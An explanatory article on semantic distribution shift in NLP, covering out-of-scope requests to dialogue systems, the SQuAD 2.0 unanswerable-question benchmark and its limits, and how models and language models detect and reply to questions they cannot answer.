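# Unanswerable questions and unseen intents as shifts that question-answering and dialogue systems meet in use

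## What counts as a semantic shift

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and work best on similar inputs, but the inputs they receive in public use are less similar. Researchers call it a *distribution shift* when a system's inputs follow a different statistical pattern, or distribution, from the data on which its developers trained or prepared it. A single input from outside the training distribution is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input. Some shifts involve only spelling or tone, while others involve inputs for which the right answer is not among those the system can produce.

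*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives two examples of *semantic shifts*. In one, a dialogue system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. In the other, a question-answering system, which looks for answers in a text, receives a question that the text does not answer. The term fits a classifier of that period fairly well, but it fits a general language model less well because of how it is defined.

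### Confidence, thresholds and scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Suppose an airline's booking assistant has three labels: book a flight, cancel a flight, and check a flight's status. Each label stands for an *intent*, the action or information the user wants, and the full list of supported intents is the assistant's *schema*. For "I need to be in Lisbon on Friday", the classifier might output probabilities of 0.94, 0.02 and 0.04. The probabilities always sum to one, even when no label fits. A request for a meal voucher might get 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32, and the classifier would label it "book a flight".

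The usual remedy is a *confidence threshold*. The developer takes the highest probability as the system's confidence and picks a cut-off, say 0.70. If the confidence is below the cut-off, the system *abstains* from giving a definite answer or taking a definite action. Instead, it tells the user so, asks for clarification or passes the case to a person. Where to put the cut-off is a judgement call. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) describes a common convention of setting it so that a high share of ordinary inputs, for example 95%, reaches it. This is practical because it requires no out-of-scope examples.

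Suppose the airline tests its assistant on 100 messages, of which 20 ask for services it does not offer. The assistant abstains on 25 messages, including 15 of those 20. Its *recall*, the share of out-of-scope messages that it recognised, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its *precision*, the share of its abstentions that were correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The other ten abstentions are *over-abstentions*, where the assistant could have helped the customer. Raising the threshold never lowers recall, but it usually leads to more over-abstentions.

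AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one out-of-scope message and one ordinary message, in which the out-of-scope message got the lower confidence. The 20 out-of-scope messages and 80 ordinary ones make 1,600 pairs, so if the out-of-scope message got the lower confidence in 1,360 of them, the AUROC is 85%. Chance is 50%, and a tie counts as half a pair (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). A good AUROC does not guarantee a good product, because a product has to run at one particular threshold. For that reason, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, consider the error rate at a fixed threshold the more practical measure.

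The voucher request could just as easily have scored 0.90 as 0.48. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, explain why with one line of probability. Let $d_{in}$ mean "this input comes from the training distribution". A classifier that has only ever seen such inputs estimates the chance of a label $y$ on the assumption that $d_{in}$ is true:

$$p(y \mid d_{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{in} \mid x)}{p(d_{in} \mid x)}$$

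Suppose the voucher message has a 10% chance of being a supported request, and a 9% chance of being both supported and a booking. The classifier assumes that every message is a supported request, so it gives "booking" a probability of 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%, even though there is a 90% chance that the message fits none of its classes. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this premise the closed set assumption, and gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which implicitly assumes that no other classes exist.

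### Semantic and background features

Arora and colleagues start from the features of an input, meaning any numerical representation $\phi(x)$ of the text $x$. They assume that these features divide into two separate lists:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x); \phi_b(x)]$$

Here $\phi_s$ holds the semantic features and $\phi_b$ the background features, and the two are statistically independent of each other. What tells them apart is their relation to the label $y$:

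$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

In words, the background features are independent of the label, and the semantic ones are not. Here $p$ is the true distribution, not a model's estimate of it. In a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, words such as "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features because they correlate with the label, while words such as "movie" and "book" are background features. If the classifier is trained on film reviews and then used on book reviews, the background features change a great deal and the semantic ones hardly at all, so this is a *background shift*. In a *semantic shift*, the change in the semantic features $\phi_s$ dominates. The paper's standard case is a class of input that never occurred in training.

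Other researchers define the same idea using labels rather than features. Hsu and colleagues say a semantic shift occurs when none of the new inputs' labels appear among the training labels. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) numbers the training labels 1 to $K$ and the test labels 1 to $K+1$, where the extra label covers everything unknown. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add that the model should respond to such a shift by making no prediction, since the label set may differ.

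The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ in some cases. Arora and colleagues count as a semantic shift a set of film reviews that annotators had minimally rewritten to reverse the verdict. The decisive words changed, but the labels are still positive and negative, so every rewritten review has a right answer on the list. The definitions would also differ if a storm tripled the share of cancellations among the airline's messages. Under the formula, the distribution of $\phi_s$ would have moved, since it depends on how common each label is, but the system would be wrong to abstain. The label-based sense is the one that matters for vouchers and unanswerable questions, because the right output is missing in those cases.

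The terms are also less settled than the formulas suggest. Background shift is often called *covariate shift*, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, however, lists the arrival of new semantic classes as an example of covariate shift, so a paper's examples are a safer guide to what it means than its terms.

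The split between semantic and background features comes from Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), who concede in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that dividing a real input into the two parts is not always easy. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that "semantics" resists rigorous definition and that detection methods that rely on it can look ad hoc. It proposes picking a comparison distribution and calling semantic whatever features the comparison lacks. That definition is cleaner, but choosing the comparison distribution is still awkward. Arora and colleagues say they assume two disjoint sets of features for simplicity. That assumption would be strained if, for example, passengers who cancel tend to write curtly, because tone would then help to predict the label and would no longer be background.

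### Three messages to one booking system

Suppose the airline's assistant learned from politely worded requests, and someone writes "yo need smth cheap to lisbon fri". The wording is new, but the right output, "book a flight", is on the list. This is a background shift, so the assistant should handle the request, and abstaining would be an error. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) build their benchmark around this point in *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP*. They give the example of a model that learned from formal language and is then given spoken language. It should process inputs whose labels it knows, however odd they sound, and flag only those whose labels it lacks.

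Besides sounding odd, slang can change the link between a word and its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive, a change that the term "background" no longer describes.

The next passenger asks, "Can I get a meal voucher for the delay?" The style is ordinary, but no label is right, so the shift is semantic. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Sentence Embedding using Only In-domain Sentences for Out-of-domain Sentence Detection*, give a similar example, in which a system for schedules and messages receives a request for an Italian restaurant. That request at least differs in vocabulary from the ones the system supports. Zheng and colleagues, whom Arora and colleagues cite for the voucher case, give a harder example of their own, in which a user says "Turn on the Bluetooth please" to a phone that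 has no Bluetooth. The phone's assistant supports many commands of the form "turn on ... please", so its confidence may well be high.

Zheng and colleagues held back 310 of the 1,310 intents in data from the development of Samsung's assistant Bixby and trained a classifier on the rest. They then used the highest probability it assigned to any intent to detect requests for the held-back ones, with an AUROC of about 73%. The same method reached about 88% on chitchat and nonsense from user logs. The hardest requests to detect are those that resemble supported ones, and users who don't know exactly what the product supports will make many of them.

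Finally, a user might paste in two sentences and ask whether one follows from the other. This input belongs to a different task, textual entailment, and the idea of classifying it by intent hardly applies. Arora and colleagues call this *task shift* and leave it out of their study. They explain in a footnote that users are often aware of what a model is for, so such inputs are unlikely in realistic settings.

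That was reasonable for a classifier behind a labelled form. It is less reasonable for a chat assistant, because people use similar chat windows, often with similar models behind them, to translate letters and plan dinners. More recent work treats stray tasks as something to plan for. *AP-OOD* (2026) opens with a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) starts from the observation that people at work ask an agent (a model that carries out tasks) follow-up questions that go beyond its assignment.

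In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned language models into 21 single-purpose assistants and sent each one 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to its job. Three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B), failed to refuse 12.24% of the English questions on average, with rates ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 to about 30% for Llama-3.3. Since the researchers supplied the questions, the test measures how models respond to stray tasks, not how often real users send them. Still, the footnote's reason for setting task shift aside looks weaker than it did in 2021.

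Real messages also mix the kinds. A voucher request can arrive in slang. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both shifts may happen at once, and they sort each case by whichever is more prominent. They count the move between two collections of entailment problems as a background shift, for instance, although one collection uses three labels and the other two, because the change of subject matter is larger. The mixing matters in practice because a single confidence score cannot separate the causes. Low confidence might mean slang, which calls for a better reading of the message, or a missing service, which calls for a polite refusal. (Their paper goes on to compare two ways of detecting the two shifts, one based on confidence and one on how probable the text is.)

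### When "out of scope" becomes a label

Suppose the airline collects 500 messages that its assistant cannot serve and retrains the classifier with a fourth label, "out of scope". That label is now the right answer for a voucher request. Is such a request still a semantic shift?

Under the label-based definition, it is not. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) sorts classes by what the developers had at training time. If they had labelled examples, the class is a "known known". If they had examples but grouped them together as background, it is a "known unknown". If they had no examples and didn't know the class existed, it is an "unknown unknown", like a request to play music sent to a chatbot trained on booking flights and checking the weather. The airline's 500 messages move vouchers from "unknown unknown" to "known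 unknown", and the problem becomes fairly ordinary supervised learning.

The same sentence can be a semantic shift for one system and routine for another. Zheng and colleagues kept the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system, out of their classifier's labelled training data. Those requests were unseen for that classifier, but they wouldn't be for one trained on them. Unanswerable questions are also a shift only for some systems. Arora and colleagues cite SQuAD 2.0 for this example, but a system trained on all of that dataset's training data has already seen thousands of unanswerable questions.

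The fourth label has to cover everything else that anyone might ask, and the airline's 500 messages may include vouchers and lost suitcases but no dog passports. Zheng and colleagues doubt that collecting examples is enough, because suitable ones are hard to collect, too many irrelevant ones unbalance the training data, and the range of possible requests is too broad for any limited sample. The label-based definition finds no semantic shift in the dog-passport request because its label, "out of scope", is familiar, but the feature-based definition finds one because the features that decide the label are unfamiliar. The feature-based definition seems more useful here, since high recall on the fourth label is evidence about the kinds of request the airline collected and may not show how well the system recognises a question about dog passports as out of scope.

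### Unanswerable from what, out of scope for what

A photograph of a horse shows a horse whatever the training set contained, but whether a question is unanswerable depends on the evidence the system is given. An airline's page about checked bags doesn't answer "Can I take my cello into the cabin?", but its page about musical instruments does. Adding that page to the evidence makes the same question answerable. Whether a request is out of scope depends in the same way on the schema. The voucher request comes into scope when the airline adds vouchers to its assistant's services, and the Bluetooth command is in scope on a phone that has Bluetooth.

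The formal definition still applies if the input $x$ is a pair, either a question and a passage or a request and a schema, because each pair has a fixed label. But the label then depends on how the two halves match, and each half may look entirely normal. No detector can therefore identify the shift from the question alone, since it would have to give the cello question the same score whichever page came with it.

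One deployed system handles the two kinds of limit separately. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. Before any search, a short call to a language model classifies the message as on or off topic. If it is on topic, the assistant fetches passages, and the model is instructed to acknowledge when they are insufficient and point the user to the support team. A question about submitting a structure can pass the topic check and still be unanswerable from the documentation.

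A general language model trained on much of the web has read about vouchers, Bluetooth and cellos, so it is hard to define what lies outside its training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and creates a clear case by training a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no typing errors, so that a typo is new to the model. *AP-OOD* adds that a generative model usually has no fixed list of output labels, so language modelling needs its own detection methods. Uppaal and colleagues avoid the problem of definition by treating data as in-distribution or not according to the dataset for the task at hand, regardless of the model's original training text.

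A deployed assistant often has no such dataset. Instead, a passage, some instructions and perhaps a list of tools (functions that the model can call) set its scope at run time. Lei and colleagues built their assistants this way. The system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the conversation) states the assistant's role, the queries it may handle, those it must refuse and a fallback reply. Editing the prompt changes the assistant's scope without retraining. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) takes a closely similar approach to image recognition, in which the user describes in ordinary language which categories count as in and which as out.

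So the label-based definition applies to these assistants only by analogy. The analogy holds in that an operator has approved a set of responses, and an input arrives whose right response, apart from a refusal, is outside that set. But training did not exclude that response, so the model may be able to produce it, and may also have been trained to decline. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about the software's configuration. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, providing one could breach regulations or professional norms even if the diagnosis is correct. The three-label flight classifier cannot give a correct but impermissible answer to a voucher request, because any label it gives is wrong. A test of a general model therefore has to specify the passage, the instructions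 or the tool list along with the input, because whether the model should answer depends on them.

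## Questions the passage does not answer: SQuAD 2.0

An extractive reading comprehension system takes a question and a passage and returns a *span*, a run of words copied from the passage. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) was one of the most widely used tests for such systems in the late 2010s. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote its questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Version 1.1 had about 100,000 questions, each with an answer in its paragraph.

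A typical system of the period, such as BiDAF, estimated how likely each word was to start the answer and how likely it was to end it, then returned the highest-scoring span. *When to Fold'em* (2021) points out that such a system always returns an answer, because some span always scores highest. The flight classifier has the same problem with labels.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that SQuAD was too easy because every question was guaranteed an answer in its passage. A model only had to pick the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. If a question starts with "when" and the paragraph contains one date, the date is a good guess. Some systems had already beaten the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1, although earlier work had shown that a distracting sentence could mislead such models. *What do Models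 Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) later found that more models answered a question correctly when it shared more words with its passage.

### Writing questions that have no answer

SQuAD 2.0 combines the existing questions with 53,775 new ones that the same paragraphs do not answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues required each new question to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a system could identify it as unanswerable by counting shared words. They also required the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. If a question asks which company someone founded in 1992, and the paragraph mentions no company, a system can reject the question without understanding it.

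Each crowdworker received a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph, highlighting a plausible wrong answer for each. The researchers showed them existing SQuAD questions for inspiration. In the tutorial, a question about how the United Nations Development Programme defines decentralization becomes one about how the local government defines it. The paragraph mentions local government, but the definition it gives is the UN agency's. The researchers dropped the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, since workers who misunderstood the task tended to quit early.

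One of the resulting questions concerns a paragraph about American conservation law. The paragraph lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible answer.

The question shares "1937" and "treaty" with the paragraph, and it asks for the name of a legal instrument. The nearest such name after "1937 treaty" is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, so a system that matches words and answer types will probably return it. To reject it, a reader has to notice that the act is a separate item in the list, with its own date, and that the paragraph describes the treaty without naming it. The treaty presumably had a name, and a model might have learned it from other text, but that answer would still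 be marked wrong because the task is to answer from the paragraph.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions from the development set (the data researchers use to tune their systems) and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | The passage gives a sea-level projection from the third assessment report, and the question asks for the fourth's |
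| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks whose extinction made them decline |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally |
| Negation | 9% | Some pharmacies outsource risky preparations, and the question asks what they have never outsourced |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops returned to Jacksonville and held it until the war ended, and the question asks after which battle they left for good |
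| Other missing information | 24% | Researchers linked a bacterium to the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it |
| Answerable after all | 7% | |

The last row is label noise, where the crowdworker wrote a question that the paragraph does answer. With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%. This noise matters little for a system that gets a third of the questions wrong, but a good deal for the best recent models.

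### A probability for "no answer"

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three existing systems: BiDAF-No-Answer, DocQA, and DocQA with ELMo word representations, which come from a pretrained language model. Besides scoring the possible spans, each system learns to estimate the probability that the question has no answer in the passage. It abstains if that probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose for each system to give the best score on the development set.

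Suppose a system gives the treaty question a 45% probability of having no answer and gives "Bald Eagle Protection Act" 50%. If it picked the most likely option, it would return the act. If it abstained whenever the probability of no answer exceeded a threshold of 40%, it would abstain here. The researchers found that tuning a threshold worked slightly better than picking the most likely option, possibly because unanswerable questions make up a third of the training data but about half of the development and test data. A system trained on the lower proportion would tend to underestimate the probability of no answer.

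These systems had examples to learn from (43,498 unanswerable questions), as the airline's assistant does once it is given an "out of scope" label. A good score on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore weaker evidence of how well a system handles questions that are unanswerable in other ways.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's answer is the same as a reference answer, ignoring details such as punctuation. F1 also gives partial credit for overlapping words. On an unanswerable question, both scores are 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. The test set has 8,862 questions, of which 4,332 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains gets

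$$\frac{4{,}332 \times 1 + 4{,}530 \times 0}{8{,}862} \approx 48.9\%$$

The best of the three systems, DocQA with ELMo, scored 66.3 F1. That is 17.4 points above the program that always abstains and 23.2 below the human score of 89.5. On SQuAD 1.1, the same architecture was only 5.4 points behind humans.

The human score of 89.5 comes from crowdworkers who were advised to spend a minute per question and knew that each paragraph would have both answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote.

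To test whether unanswerable questions needed to be written by hand, Rajpurkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions generated automatically in two ways. One method paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared words with the questions. The other edited existing questions by rule, swapping names and numbers for similar ones and words for their antonyms. DocQA with ELMo scored 83.0 F1 with the swapped paragraphs and 89.6 with the edited questions, but only 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. All three datasets used the same training and test articles, so the gap is probably due to how the questions were made.

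The planted wrong answers also misled both systems and people. When a system answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the crowdworker's plausible one in 49% to 55% of cases, depending on the system. When people wrongly answered these questions, their answers matched the plausible one 46% of the time.

### Passing the human score, and what carried over

Systems closed the gap in less than a year. The first entries on Stanford's leaderboard, from May 2018, are the three systems from the paper. That November, Google entered a system based on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, which scored 83.1 F1. The earliest entry above the human result on both measures is dated 20 March 2019. It combined BERT-based models, came from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK, and exceeded the human F1 score by 0.02 points.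 By June 2021 the top entry had an F1 score of 93.2.

In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) tried a SQuAD 2.0 system on much simpler questions. They took single sentences from a collection of texts annotated for events and asked where or when an event had happened. For example, they paired the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes" with the question "When was the arrest?" The sentence contains no time expression that a system could mistake for the answer. They called such questions non-competitive. In their competitive questions, the sentence did contain a time or place, but it belonged to something other than the event in the question.

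Their BERT model scored 78.4 on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. On the new ones it scored 28.5 when the sentence had no candidate answer and 20.8 when it had one. Each unanswerable question earns either 1 or 0, so these scores measure recall, and the model recognised roughly a quarter of the new questions as unanswerable. Some of the drop may come from stilted wording, such as "Where is the loss?", and the model's score on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4. But that fall was far smaller, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop on unanswerable questions.

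It is strange that a model trained on hard cases fails on easy ones. This may be because every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 came with a plausible wrong answer, so the model saw few passages in training that contained no plausible answer.

Sulem and colleagues improved the model's results by first training it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. After further training on SQuAD 2.0, the model scored 75.6 on the non-competitive questions and 46.4 on the competitive ones. A variant trained only to tell contradictions from everything else scored 47.2 and 26.0. This variant did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0 itself, with 82.6 F1 against 81.9, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the model that did far worse on unfamiliar questions.

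In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a similar problem inside two language models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Using SQuAD 2.0 and three other datasets, they trained a small classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the classifier recognised about 87% of unanswerable questions. On datasets it had not been trained on, the share it recognised fell by 30.2% on average.

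Their own method is simpler. They average the activations $\mathbf{h}$ over unanswerable examples, subtract the average over answerable ones, and measure how far a new input lies in the resulting direction:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answerable}}, \qquad \text{score} = \mathbf{h} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

They compute such a direction at many points in the network and keep the one that most increases the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. Recall within a dataset was a little lower than the classifier's, at 82% to 84%, but it fell by only 7.4% on unseen datasets. So the models' representation of answerability does seem to be partly shared between datasets. But the best threshold differed between datasets, and recalibrating it improved the results further. A threshold tuned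 on SQuAD 2.0, as in the 2018 experiments, may therefore be wrong for questions from another source, even if the underlying score still works.

### Language models on the same questions

General language models did badly on SQuAD 2.0 at first. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) cites a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT scored 18% on exact match, lower than a program that always abstains would score. The evaluators attributed this to ChatGPT's tendency to answer unanswerable questions.

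Sekharan and colleagues tested newer models on 10,000 questions from the development set, 5,010 of them unanswerable. They told each model to return an empty answer when the passage did not support any answer. They also fine-tuned (further trained) three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. The table gives recall on the unanswerable questions, calculated from their counts.

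| Model | Recall without fine-tuning | Recall after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1% | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.2% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 88.1% |

Claude and Gemini each abstained on only a little over 3% of the answerable questions, and the open-weight models abstained on even fewer before fine-tuning. Without training on the task, the weaker models mainly err by answering when they should abstain. Special training does not always raise recall above 90%. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reports recall of 72% for a Qwen3 model and 73% for a Llama model on the full development set, after training on a filtered subset of SQuAD 2.0 questions.

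After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B reached an exact-match score of 94.2 on the development set, higher than any entry on Stanford's leaderboard. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the leaderboard uses a hidden test set, while the development questions have been public since 2018 and may have been in the training data of any of these models.

Claude answered 426 of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 564. Sekharan and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-6 Luna, each answer with its passage and question, but without SQuAD's label. GPT-6 Luna judged 90% of Claude's answers and 92% of Gemini's to be complete and supported by the passage.

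Either the judge is too lenient or many of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are a quite credible explanation, since 7% of the questions in the 2018 sample were mislabelled. If that share holds for all 5,010 unanswerable questions, about 350 of them have an answer in the passage, and a perfect reader would answer those. The judge accepted 385 answers from Claude and 517 from Gemini, and both figures are within the margin of error for a sample of 100. But the crowdworkers wrote these questions to make a wrong answer look right, and a language model acting as judge could make the same mistake as the model it is judging. Sekharan and colleagues leave the question open and call for people to check the disputed answers.

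The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B answered only 270 of the unanswerable questions, fewer than the estimated 350 with wrong labels. If that estimate is about right, the model learned both how to read and some of the crowdworkers' labelling habits from fine-tuning. Either way, SQuAD 2.0 is no longer very useful for comparing the strongest models. It is still used in larger tests, such as *AbstentionBench* (2025), which includes a sample of 3,500 of its questions.

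### Questions from people who have not seen the passage

The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had the paragraph in front of them and knew the answer was missing. People who type a question into a search engine usually haven't read the page that might answer it, and they ask because they want to know, so their unanswerable questions could well differ in kind from the crowdworkers'.

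In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) examined two datasets of this sort. Natural Questions consists of anonymised Google searches in English, and TyDi QA consists of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote because they were curious about the answer. For each question, an annotator later searched a Wikipedia article for a paragraph that answered it. Annotators found no such paragraph for about half of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% of those in TyDi QA.

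Asai and Choi found that strong systems could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 94.1% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, 82.5% on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA. Natural Questions and TyDi QA are harder partly because a system has to search a whole article, which averages 131 paragraphs in Natural Questions, whereas SQuAD supplies a single paragraph. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) summarises an analysis by Yatskar (2019), which also found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy to detect.

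The labels are less certain too. Pairs of Natural Questions annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether the article answered the question, less often than the system agreed with the final label. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) had annotators recheck yes/no questions that already had a recorded answer. Most of the annotators found no answer for 13% of the questions from TyDi QA and 19% of those from another dataset, BoolQ. A passage can partly answer a real question, whereas crowdworkers who set out to write unanswerable questions usually make them clearly unanswerable.

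Asai and Choi examined 800 natural questions to find out why such questions go unanswered. They took 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA, the latter in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. They chose only questions that the original annotators had unanimously judged to have no answer.

In the Natural Questions sample, 51% of the questions were retrieval misses, meaning reasonable questions paired with an article in which no single paragraph answered them. About half of these asked for a simple fact that was available elsewhere, such as the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us*. The rest needed a longer explanation or evidence from several places. Another 38% were invalid questions, too vague or malformed to have a definite answer, like "the judds love can build a bridge album". For 8%, the annotators had overlooked an answer in the article. Only 3% had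 a false premise, such as "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", when none came out that year.

The TyDi QA sample had fewer invalid questions and more retrieval misses. Missing simple facts alone accounted for 50% of the questions in Russian, the lowest share, and 74% in Telugu, the highest.

Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, had earlier classified 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions. They found that 42% had no answer in the article and another 12% were unlikely ever to have one on Wikipedia. About a third were incomplete, vague, impossible to interpret without context or not questions at all, and 2% had a false premise. These findings agree closely with Asai and Choi's, although the two teams drew up their categories independently.

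SQuAD 2.0 has a very different mix of questions. In 69 of the 100 questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected, the crowdworker had negated, reversed, swapped or otherwise contradicted something in the passage. Only 24 simply asked for information missing from the passage, which is the most common reason that questions in the natural data are unanswerable. The objection is therefore right about the mix of questions, and recall on SQuAD 2.0 does not predict recall on search queries.

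But the two conditions that Rajpurkar and colleagues set, relevance and a plausible wrong answer, do occur in real use. Asai and Choi's system for Natural Questions wrongly answered only 7% of the invalid questions, but 24% of the questions about simple facts that the article lacked. For "who sang the song angel of my life", the article was about "My Life", a song by Billy Joel, and the system returned "Billy Joel" with high confidence. As in the Bald Eagle Protection Act example, the text contained a plausible wrong answer, but here nobody had arranged for it to be there. A search engine looks for pages that resemble the question, so it will often supply plausible wrong answers by accident. Retrieval systems built on language models have the same problem.

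### What to reply when there is no answer

SQuAD 2.0's scoring gives full marks for an empty reply to any unanswerable question, so it does not test what a system should say instead of an answer. Selective prediction, a related approach in which a system abstains whenever it is likely to be wrong, also covers only whether to answer. Ravichander and colleagues objected to treating all unanswerable questions alike, and their dataset shows why a person asking might need different replies.

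Crowdworkers wrote 1,750 questions about the privacy policies of 35 mobile apps. They saw each app's name, description and screenshots, but not its policy, and addressed their questions to an imaginary privacy assistant. Seven experts with legal training then looked for answers in the policies and recorded why 573 of the questions had none.

The experts could not understand about 4% of these. Of the rest, half were questions that a privacy policy might be expected to answer. A third concerned privacy but were outside the scope of a policy, such as whether the messaging app Viber had ever had a privacy breach. The remaining 17%, such as "will the app consume much space?", had nothing to do with privacy. Among the questions that a policy might answer, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Nearly all the others, about 180 of the original 573 or a little under a third, were clear, reasonable questions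 that the app's policy did not address.

For those 180, the system needs to tell the user that the policy doesn't cover the point. If someone asks whether an app sells their data and the policy doesn't mention sales, "no" would be a dangerous guess, and an empty reply would hide the omission, which might affect the user's decision to install the app. A search of other websites may turn up a claim about the company's practices, but that claim won't show what the company has committed to in the policy.

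The missing DVD date calls for the opposite approach, because any reliable source will do. Asai and Choi looked for the simple facts that were missing in Natural Questions. They found about three quarters of them on websites other than Wikipedia, and most of the rest on a different Wikipedia page. A system with access to a search engine should therefore check other sources before it reports that it found no answer. If it still finds nothing, it should list the sources it checked rather than claim that there is no answer, because the date may be given somewhere it didn't search.

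Some questions, 26% of the Natural Questions sample, were unanswerable only because of the rules of the task. An extractive system asked how a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Swiss mountain dog, for example, has to find one paragraph that makes the comparison. Asai and Choi recommended letting models write answers in their own words and draw on several documents. Current language models can do both, so they should no longer abstain on many of these questions.

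The natural response to a vague question is to ask what the person meant. Asai and Choi noticed that small edits would fix many of the ambiguous questions, and they suggested that annotators make those edits or ask for clarification instead of marking the questions unanswerable. A dialogue system can ask the user directly. This adds a turn to the conversation, which is usually a much smaller problem than answering the wrong question.

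When a question rests on a false premise, a useful reply corrects it. For the Harry Potter question, that reply is that no film in the series came out in 2008 because the sixth was postponed to 2009. Many SQuAD 2.0 questions also need a correction, although the benchmark only requires systems to abstain. A helpful reader who was asked when Union forces left Jacksonville for good would reply, using only the passage, that they held the city until the end of the war.

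Some newer tests do score the content of a refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports how often a model declines an unanswerable question and how often it both declines and gives a correct clarification, as judged by another language model. A model that outputs "I don't know" for every question could score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

The question about storage space, by contrast, is outside a privacy assistant's scope. Even a complete privacy policy is unlikely to answer it, and rephrasing won't help. Like the passenger who asks a booking system for a meal voucher, the user has come to the wrong service. The assistant should say so and, if it can, point to the right one.

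## Requests outside a dialogue system's list of services: CLINC150

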